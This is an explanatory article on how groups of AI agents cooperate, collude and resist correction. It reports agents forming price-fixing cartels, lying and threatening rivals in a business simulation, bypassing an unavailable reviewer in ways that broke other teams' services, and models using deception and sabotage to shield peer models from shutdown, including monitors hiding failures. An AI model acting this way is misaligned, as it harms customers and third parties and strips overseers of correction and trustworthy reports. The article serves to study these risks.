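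Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine models by comparing what agents told the group with what they answered in private. The further *c* was above the limit, the less discussion helped. Agents hid disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Making agents state their private answers every time helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering were especially likely to adopt the majority's view privately, and switching off their reasoning improved the results of discussion.

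That last finding is in tension with Anthropic's statement that more intelligent models perform better on hidden facts. Li and colleagues also found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Something other than general ability may explain Mythos 5's lead, but Anthropic doesn't identify it.

Deliberately adding a dissenter also has uneven effects. When Li and colleagues instructed one agent in a group of four to be adversarial, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% in GPT-4.1 groups but fell from 89% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The Gemini groups were already sharing facts well, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted this. An owner who adds a dissenter to a team would have to test the effect with the particular model.

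Training agents to be more suspicious may have side effects outside discussions. Anderson points to Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the simulation after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic also left out some business training, so the resistance training may not have been the cause, or not the only one. Anderson also worries that agents trained to resist exploitation will hold more firmly to their current goals and be harder for people to correct.

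People handle the same dilemma by making trust depend on circumstances. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from witnesses who have an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. An agent could similarly distinguish claims that conflict with each other from a new claim that contradicts nobody. If one agent says "the bridge is open" and another says "the bridge is closed", one of them is wrong. "A dam is about to release water" contradicts nobody, and is worth checking before the group votes. But a competent liar will also prefer claims that contradict nobody, like the slander that Ash spread, and agents that can only talk to one another may have no way to check them.

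### When every copy makes the same choice

Copies of one model acted alike in several of Anthropic's experiments. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build impressive things, more than half chose one of two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

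In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. At one stage they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were little better than one.

Agents that all make the same choice about a shared resource can break a system. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a computer with limited capacity and gave them no means of coordinating. The agents wrote programs that requested a place for their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the computer accepted 117. A warning from one agent could cause a similar rush if every agent that received it checked the claim with the same server at once.

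The agents also all defected at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could talk to each other. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the same uniformity had led all the agents to cooperate, it would have looked like solidarity.

Uniformity also helps sellers avoid competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents buy the same product at the same wholesale price and resell it, and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices to the penny even when they couldn't exchange messages, by watching the public listings.

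Anthropic also calls the second result collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition between sellers with equal costs should also lead to equal prices, just above the wholesale price. A cartel would keep prices well above cost, but Anthropic gives no prices for these runs. The runs with a private channel are much clearer evidence, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Still, the silent price matching shows that removing a message channel does not stop agents from responding to one another. Nor would removing it stop them from copying a protective habit they could see.

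One experiment suggests that copies of the same model can learn to work differently from one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Over a long run, the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents working separately.

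Much of that gap comes from the set-up. The group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text processed. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so each found some that the other missed, and an owner looking for weaknesses would do well to use both. The agents in the group had been told to work together, so their division of labour is not evidence that agents will organise a defence unasked.

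### What carries over to other models

Of Anthropic's findings, the hidden-facts failure has the best support outside Claude, because Li and colleagues found it in models from four other companies and in people. Conformity has some support too, since OpenAI's test agents copied one another's names and wording on the German wikis. But those agents were reading the same pages, whereas many of Anthropic's agents made identical choices before seeing anyone else's.

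The truce rates are the least likely to carry over. They varied greatly even between Claude models released within months of each other, and it is unclear whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to settle conflicts. It would be better for owners if it did, because a developer could then test for the behaviour and preserve it in later models. The study appeared as a blog post without a full paper or code, so outsiders cannot easily rerun it with other models.

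Every run of the codebase experiment used three copies of the same model, which probably made peace easier. An agent can predict a copy of itself nearly correctly by asking what it would do in the copy's place, and a proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to all three. Agents that belong to different companies' customers would have less basis for predicting each other. A truce also needs everyone's consent, so one agent that keeps escalating, like Opus 4.6, could prevent an agreement that two Mythos 5 agents would otherwise have reached.

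## Whether cooperation lasts when it costs something

A truce spares every agent that joins it further sabotage, but an agent that warns others mostly benefits them, and uses effort it could have spent on its own task. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which agents that care only about their own results would keep warning each other.

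### Agents that expect to meet again

Suppose two agents repeatedly get the chance to warn each other, and their choices form a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that receives a warning without giving one scores *T* = 5. If both warn, each scores *R* = 3, and if neither does, each scores *P* = 1. An agent that warns and gets nothing back scores 0. In a single meeting, an agent scores higher by staying silent, whatever the other does.

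If they expect to meet again, each can cooperate until the other betrays it and then never cooperate again, a strategy known as the grim trigger. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of *R*/(1 − δ). One that betrays its partner gets *T* once and *P* in every later round. Cooperation is stable if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

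With scores of 5, 3 and 1, δ must be at least one half, so the agents must expect to play at least two rounds on average. Agents that share an owner and a channel, like Doug and Mira, probably satisfy this condition, but two strangers that meet once on Moltbook do not. Satisfying it only means that cooperation can last once it exists. Never warning each other is also stable, because neither agent gains by starting to warn alone.

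The grim trigger works poorly for warnings because an agent that noticed an attack and kept quiet looks just like one that noticed nothing. A partner that punishes silence will therefore sometimes punish an honest agent. The strategy also ends cooperation permanently after a single failure. If each of two agents fails to cooperate by mistake in 1% of rounds, their cooperation has only a 37% chance of lasting 50 rounds.

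### Reputation among strangers

Agents that seldom meet the same partner twice may still gain from helping if others hear about it. Under indirect reciprocity, one agent helps another, and a third party later helps the first because of its good record. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition for the simplest such rule, which is to help anyone whose record is good enough. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *q* the probability of knowing a partner's record. The rule withstands free riders, who take help and give none, if

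$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If an agent that gives a warning loses a tenth of what the recipient gains, cooperation can last when agents know the records of only slightly more than one partner in ten. But an agent that can return under a new name has no record to protect, and a record of the warnings an agent gave would omit those it withheld.

Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents that help everyone do just as well under the simple rule as agents that follow it. If such agents take over the population, nobody refuses to help free riders, and free riders return. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, the rule also fails to keep cooperation stable once agents make mistakes. An agent that rightly refuses to help a free rider gets the same bad mark as the free rider. Theorists have identified eight sturdier rules, the "leading eight", which also consider whom an agent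 refused to help. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, these rules produce almost complete cooperation when everyone adopts them. They require somebody to keep a more detailed record.

### When one warning is enough for everyone

Often a single warning protects the whole group, so each agent would rather another gave it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this situation. Suppose *n* agents have all noticed an attack. Each gains *b* if anyone warns, and whoever warns pays *c*. If the agents are alike and choose independently, each stays silent with some probability *g*. In equilibrium, the cost of warning must equal the expected loss from staying silent, which is *b* times the chance that all the others stay silent too:

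$$c = b\,g^{\,n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{nobody warns}) = g^{\,n} = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If every agent benefits from a warning, but the agent that gives it loses a tenth of that benefit, then in a group of two, each agent warns 90% of the time, and the chance that nobody warns is 1%. In a group of ten, each agent warns only 23% of the time, and that chance rises to about 8%. A larger group is more likely to include an agent that notices an attack, but each agent that notices is less likely to warn the others.

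An owner can lower the risk by reducing what an agent loses when it gives a warning, for example by not counting the time against its task. Halving that loss cuts the chance that none of ten agents gives a warning from about 8% to 3.6%. The owner can also appoint one agent to give all the warnings. That agent then has no reason to wait for the others, who don't need to duplicate its work. But someone has to choose the agent in advance, so this is a designed defence rather than spontaneous coordination.

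People do not follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. The formula may also fail for copies of one model, because they might all warn or all stay silent.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games. One was a volunteer's dilemma, in which volunteers score 0, the others score 1 if somebody volunteers, and everyone scores −5 if nobody does. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its real choice. Across all six games, models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of cases.

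In groups of three to five, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash backed out of volunteering whenever another player had also promised to volunteer, and volunteered when nobody had promised. Shi and colleagues class both kinds of broken promise as "win-win", because the group is no worse off if the other players keep their word. But if two agents running on GPT-5-mini had both promised to report an attack, each would rely on the other and nobody would report it. By contrast, Qwen3-235B always did what it had announced in groups of three and four, even when that meant nobody volunteered.

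The researchers assigned these promises and told the models to maximise their own payout, so agents may be more likely to keep promises they make themselves. The share of broken promises in this game showed no trend between 3 and 10 players. This is only weak evidence against the group-size effect, because the formula describes players that have made no announcements.

### Agents that share a goal or help anyway

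The theory so far assumes that each agent counts only its own benefit. Agents working towards a shared goal have reason to count everyone's, so a warning is worth *nb* to each of them instead of *b*. With the same cost as before, this makes silence much less likely:

| Agents that noticed the attack | Chance that nobody warns if each counts only its own benefit | Chance that nobody warns if each counts the whole group's benefit |
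|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 0.1% |

*AgentVerse* (2023) describes an early example in which agents shared the goal of crafting items. When one agent proposed to collect the materials while its partner waited, the partner suggested that both collect them. Agents that finished early helped the others. They lost little by helping, since it also advanced their own goal.

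Some agents help whether or not they benefit. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models in a social dilemma divided into self-interested and altruistic types, and that rewording the instructions did not change a model's type. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to avert a shared loss. Some models played alongside scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution useless. Each of these models still contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

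An agent like this might keep warning others even if none of them ever helped it in return. This helps its peers but sets back its owner's work, as when OpenAI's agents gave up their own tasks for the group in July 2026. The protection also depends on a tendency of one model, which the next version may not have.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which restraint means giving up some immediate gain every month. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each decides privately how much to catch, the simulation reveals the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. The group can therefore take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If less than 5 tonnes remain, the fish population collapses. Two similar scenarios involve a shared pasture and a polluted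 river.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, each in five runs of every scenario. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%. Most of the models never sustained it for the full year, and usually exhausted it within two months.

Piatti and colleagues blame overuse on the models' failure to foresee how their catches would add up. Selfishness does not seem to have been the main cause. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. That prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also told agents the largest catch the resource could sustain, so some of the improvement may have come from having that number. Letting agents talk to each other also reduced overuse by 21%.

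The researchers then let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three months before adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a lot at first, and the others persuaded it to take less.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a more capable troublemaker. They gave one of four agents a plan that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and revised during the game. The plans covered six strategies, including greed, lying, threats and panic buying. According to the study's summary, cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds without overusing the resource, while uncooperative strategies caused collapse within 1 to 7 rounds.

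How much difference a defector made depended on the model. Without one, only the groups running on GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini lasted all 12 rounds in every run. Llama 3.3 70B groups did so in just 20% of runs, and Mistral-7B groups collapsed after one round with or without a defector. GPT-5-mini groups with a defector survived an average of six rounds, and a fifth of them lasted all 12. For most models, though, a single defector did great damage to the group.

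One greedy agent is enough to empty the lake. Suppose three agents each take 10 tonnes a month and the fourth takes 25. They catch 55 tonnes in total, so the lake starts the second month with 90 tonnes, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30, which is less than they want to take. The greedy agent ends up with at most 100 tonnes, although it could have had 120 by taking 10 a month for a year. The others could save the lake by cutting their own catches to 8 tonnes each. But that would reward the greedy agent, which would get 300 tonnes in a year while each of the others got only 96.

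Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test remedies, such as letting the group exclude the defector. Peer warnings are also less fragile than a shared lake in one way, because if one agent in four stops giving them, the other three still can.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that newer models manage a shared resource better than 2024 models did, at least when no agent sets out to exploit it. They still fail when the rules change. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) used a variant of GovSim. In one setting, groups lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.2 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but only 7.8 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In two other settings, no GPT-5.4 Mini agent survived.

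### Generosity across ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested indirect reciprocity with a donor game. In each round, the software paired 12 agents at random and let one member of each pair give part of its resources to the other. The recipient got twice what the donor gave. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect repayment from the recipient. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice. Each run lasted ten generations, and every agent had instructions to finish with as much as possible.

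Every gift doubled in value, so in theory cooperation can last only if donors know a partner's record more than half the time. This condition held from the second round on, because donors always saw how much the recipient had last given. Yet only Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous over the generations, and only in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became more generous in several runs before cooperation collapsed.

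Small early differences may have determined which Claude runs succeeded. In the three that did, agents in the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups starting below some threshold of giving are bound to end in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same model under the same rules can end in cooperation or defection.

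### Reasoning models and the common pot

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason at length before answering often contributed less to a common pot than models that don't. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into the pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. When all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, but everyone ends up with more if all contribute than if none do. The prompts did not tell agents what to aim for.

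Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without long reasoning, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people in a similar experiment. GPT-4o agents contributed an average of 13.7. Agents running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 5.4 and contributed five or fewer 69% of the time.

Reasoning may not be the cause, because these models differ in many other ways. Within one model, o3-mini, contributions instead rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

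*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas. In one-off games, all the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less often in the public goods game. As a group, the models achieved 7% of the gain available from full cooperation.

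Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The result therefore partly measures how well the models follow instructions. An owner's instruction to finish a task might also make an agent less cooperative if the agent treats a warning as a distraction, but these games do not test that.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation serve a player's own interest. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, they achieved 59% of the possible gain. Full cooperation was possible in theory, because in this prisoner's dilemma the grim trigger strategy (cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect) can sustain it when the chance of another round is at least 50%. Letting players delegate their choices to a mediator raised the figure to 70%, and letting them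 sign contracts with payments attached raised it to 80%.

Reputation worked much less well. Players that met a new partner each round and saw its recent record achieved 32% of the possible gain. When they also saw the records of the partner's past partners, which the more robust rules of indirect reciprocity require, this fell to 23%. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. If agents treat warnings the same way, a record of honest warnings may benefit an agent very little.

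*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents tend to become less willing to cooperate as they recall more past rounds. But the effect depends on the model and the game. Without explicit reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated at least 99.5% of the time in a public goods game, whether it saw no history or 80 past rounds.

Over time, owners may switch to whichever agents earn the most. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worry that this competition may push deployed systems towards aggressive behaviour. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated such competition, the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2% in one-off games as the more cooperative models died out, but rose from 59% to 99% in games with repeated meetings.

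### Who supplied the rewards and punishments

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the means of enforcing cooperation and the agents decided how to use them. In the donor game, donors chose how to treat a stingy recipient. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent's strategy was to open with a gift of 62%, then roughly match what the recipient had last given, with a separate, lower scale for anyone who had given less than 24%. But the software provided the record of past gifts, and nobody could falsify it. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened that record to a single step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

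In another version, a donor could spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up poorer than without the option. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average. Punishment was too rare to explain much of their gain, which may have come from the threat of punishment or from luck.

In the public goods game, agents could choose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Llama 3.3 70B agents chose the first group more than 99% of the time but hardly punished anyone. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that such cooperation would last. Rewards may be enough for agents already inclined to contribute, but would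 do little to stop one determined not to.

Agents in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment had more say, since they proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The software then enforced the winning proposal. GovSim gave agents no such tools, so they could only try to talk the greedy newcomer into catching less. This is the clearest case of agents trying to enforce a rule without being given a means to do so, and they often failed.

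An agent's threat can also do more harm than the offence it is meant to prevent. In one of the plans that Kulshreshtha and colleagues generated, an agent warned that if anyone took more than 8 units, it would take 40 in every later round. Groups with this kind of punisher lasted longer than groups with any other kind of defector, because the punisher cooperated until someone broke the limit. After that it punished everyone, including the agents that had kept to the limit.

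Whatever sustains cooperation among agents can also sustain cooperation that harms outsiders. University at Buffalo's *Robot teamups* (2025) describes GPT-4 agents that sold the same product and learned to cooperate to raise their profits without being told to, much as Anthropic's Claude agents fixed prices. An owner who records which agents help each other should therefore also record whom that help harms.

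## Agents that behave well alone and worse in a group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved that a person cannot always stop a group of agents, even when each agent on its own would let a person stop it. Safe members therefore do not guarantee a group in which people can intervene, an ability that matters most when other protections have failed.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

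An agent is corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. The usual model is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). In it, an agent is unsure how much a human would value an action. It can act at once, wait for the human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off. The agent is corrigible in this model if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative.

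Suppose an agent is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 6, because the human vetoes the action if it would be harmful. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the agent should wait if *e* is below 40%. The agent has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

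Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to several agents that choose at the same time. They call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others switch themselves off. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. In the paper's definition, a group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives.

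An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which two nations' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system is individually corrigible because, when the other is off, it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. If both wait, neither gains by acting. But if one acts, the other does better by acting too (3 against 2), so both acting is also an equilibrium and the group is not corrigible. If neither system will switch itself off, each does better by waiting if it thinks the chance of the other waiting is above one third. A believable message saying "I will wait" could raise that estimate enough to keep both under human control. Spontaneous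 coordination would therefore help here, although Agrawal and colleagues leave communication out of their model.

In the main example, a promise to wait would not be enough. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other to lose money. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly. By their own estimates, the agents do better if both wait (0.39 and 0.40) than if both launch (−0.10 and 0.10). But when the second agent waits, the first does slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39), and the second then does better by launching too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

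Agrawal and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values of the two actions on their own and *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) their value together. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

and the first agent will wait only if it would wait when deciding alone about an action worth *z*. When an agent's beliefs about a value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it waits if

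$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β measures how erratically the human chooses. In the advertising example, σ² and β are both 1, and each agent expects its own campaign to earn *m* and the other's to lose *m*. An agent on its own waits as long as *m* is at most 0.5. If the other agent launches, the limit falls to 0.2 for the first agent and 0.3 for the second. So for any *m* between 0.3 and 0.5, each agent would defer to the manager if it were alone, yet both launching is an equilibrium.

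If the values of the two actions add up, *z* equals *u*₁ whatever the other agent does, and any number of corrigible agents will form a corrigible group. But agents that share a budget or edit the same code will rarely meet this condition, and Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining values. The theorem is about idealised agents that calculate expected values, so experiments are needed to find out how groups of language models behave.

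### Teams that ignore their own objectors

Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which unethical choices could better serve the business goal. In ten tasks, a consultancy staffed by manager, specialist and intern agents wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. One client was a regional bank seeking higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

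A language model graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using principles taken from Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect scores. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also found the teams' work less ethical, though by only 0.87 standard deviations.

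The transcripts suggest two reasons why agents behaved worse in a group. First, a manager divided the work, and an agent that only had to project revenues or search the web did not consider who might get hurt. Second, when other agents emailed their peers to warn them about ethical concerns, colleagues busy with their own parts ignored the warnings and then stopped writing to the agents that sent them. In one software run, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

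Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. The table shows how much difference working in a team made, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

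With Opus 4.5, the newer model, the ethical gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, but so did the teams' business advantage. In the third, news recommendations, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4 teams showed gaps about as large as those with Opus 4.1. GPT models were graded against OpenAI's published rules, and their teams differed from single agents in only some scenarios. Teams are therefore not always less ethical than single agents, but an owner can't assume that a model that behaves well alone will also behave well in a team.

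Teams scored higher on ethics when fewer of their members had instructions to ignore it. But the gap with Opus 4.1 did not depend on such instructions, and simple forms of review did not close it.

### Favours that bypass a reviewer

The consultancy's agents shared a goal. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) instead gave two agents separate tasks in the same code repository and no reward for helping each other. One agent, Alice, needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, Bob. Alice cannot edit the file and has instructions to send such requests to a reviewer, a program that approves only changes that harm nobody else. But the reviewer has become unavailable, and Bob still has permission to edit its own files. Choudhury and colleagues call it a favour if Bob makes the change for Alice without review.

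Other teams run services that depend on the same files, but they are not present to object. Some tasks are traps in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service, but a safe alternative would work just as well for Alice. Within a run, Alice always needs Bob's files and Bob never needs Alice's, so Bob cannot expect a favour in return.

The researchers tested four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and two small, fast models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. They used two benchmarks, FavorBench, which consists of small artificial repositories, and CooperBench, which uses feature requests from real open-source projects.

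| What the file's owner did | FavorBench | CooperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Made the change | 46.9% | 69.8% |
| Approved of it without making it | 19.4% | 0.8% |
| Did nothing | 32.3% | 25.6% |
| Refused | 1.4% | 3.9% |

Owners rarely refused on either benchmark. When they didn't help, they usually did nothing. On FavorBench, owners volunteered 52.2% of the favours, meaning that the agent needing the favour had asked only the reviewer, and the owner saw the request in their shared channel and helped. On CooperBench, owners volunteered 15.9%. DeepSeek agents asked the owner directly in fewer than 10% of FavorBench tasks, but their partners often helped anyway.

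Of the favours on trap tasks, 43.7% broke an absent team's service. In one version of the test, 75% of Gemini's favours on these tasks did harm. At most 1.4% of Claude's did, although Claude agents did favours on about 29% of all tasks. These rates apply when the approved route is blocked, and some owners would welcome a harmless favour in that situation. But Bob could rarely tell whether a favour was harmless, which is why there was a reviewer.

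Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies with the GPT agents, which did favours on 86% of tasks by default. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped direct requests, but owners still volunteered favours on 61% of tasks, and the share of favours that did harm hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, but Alice then could not finish any task while the reviewer was away.

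So instructions to individual agents prevented the harm when they restricted the agent giving help. The rule about requests failed because it left Bob free to act on whatever it saw. Removing the shared channel reduced the share of tasks with favours to 20%, since Bob could no longer see requests meant for the reviewer.

Two other remedies made favours safer without banning them. In runs made up entirely of trap tasks, agents broke an absent team's service in about 34% of tasks by default. A penalty for harmful favours cut the rate to 17%, partly because agents did fewer favours. Telling agents exactly which earlier edit had broken something cut the rate to 18%, even though favours became more common.

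Bob's helpfulness also depended on how many turns it had. With 15 turns per task, GPT agents did favours on 86% of tasks. With eight turns they did so on 43%, and with four they stopped, although they still completed nearly all their own work. When the researchers told them to help if possible, they did favours on 87% of tasks even with four turns, so they had been able to help but had put their own tasks first. If warnings follow the same pattern, agents with few turns will stop giving them, even if they warned their peers reliably in a test that allowed more.

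### Models that protect other models from deletion

Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would result in the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, although nobody had asked them to. According to Fortune, the models used deception and sabotage. The researchers call this behavior "peer preservation".

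Dawn Song, the study's lead author, says in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* that companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, and that a monitor protecting its peer will not report the peer's failures. The owner would then see a clean record and trust both agents more.

Some critics find the result unsurprising. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that models learn from human data and that "humans are protective by default", so a model that shields another may only be imitating people. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute prefers to say models are "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better. Others suspect the set-up produced the result, perhaps because the models recognised they were in a simulation.

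Yujin Potter, one of the study's authors, replied that the team never claimed that models have a genuine motive to protect each other. The name "peer preservation" describes the outcome. This answers the objection about motives. That objection matters little to an owner anyway, because a monitor that hides a failure does the same damage whether its loyalty is real or imitated. The objection about the set-up is more serious. If a model treats the test as a story, it might delete a real peer without hesitation, and the experiment would be weak evidence about deployed monitors. But models might also behave better when they suspect a test, so the experiment could instead understate the problem.

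The imitation that Dickerson describes could also produce useful warnings. A model cannot easily tell from the text alone whether it is protecting a peer from fraud or from a justified shutdown. A peer may ask for help in the same words whether it faces deletion because of an error or because it is dangerous.

### The same rules in five simulated towns

In the experiments so far, all the agents in a group usually ran on the same model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) also tested a mixed group. The study ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents that had to earn energy to survive and could pass laws by a 70% vote. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of models.

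The rules in every town banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the study, gives these results from one representative run:

| Town | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town ended after about 4 days |
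| Mixed | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten survived |

Grok's town had fewer total crimes than Gemini's only because it ended sooner; both recorded about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but failed to keep themselves alive, so a low crime count alone doesn't mean a group is healthy.

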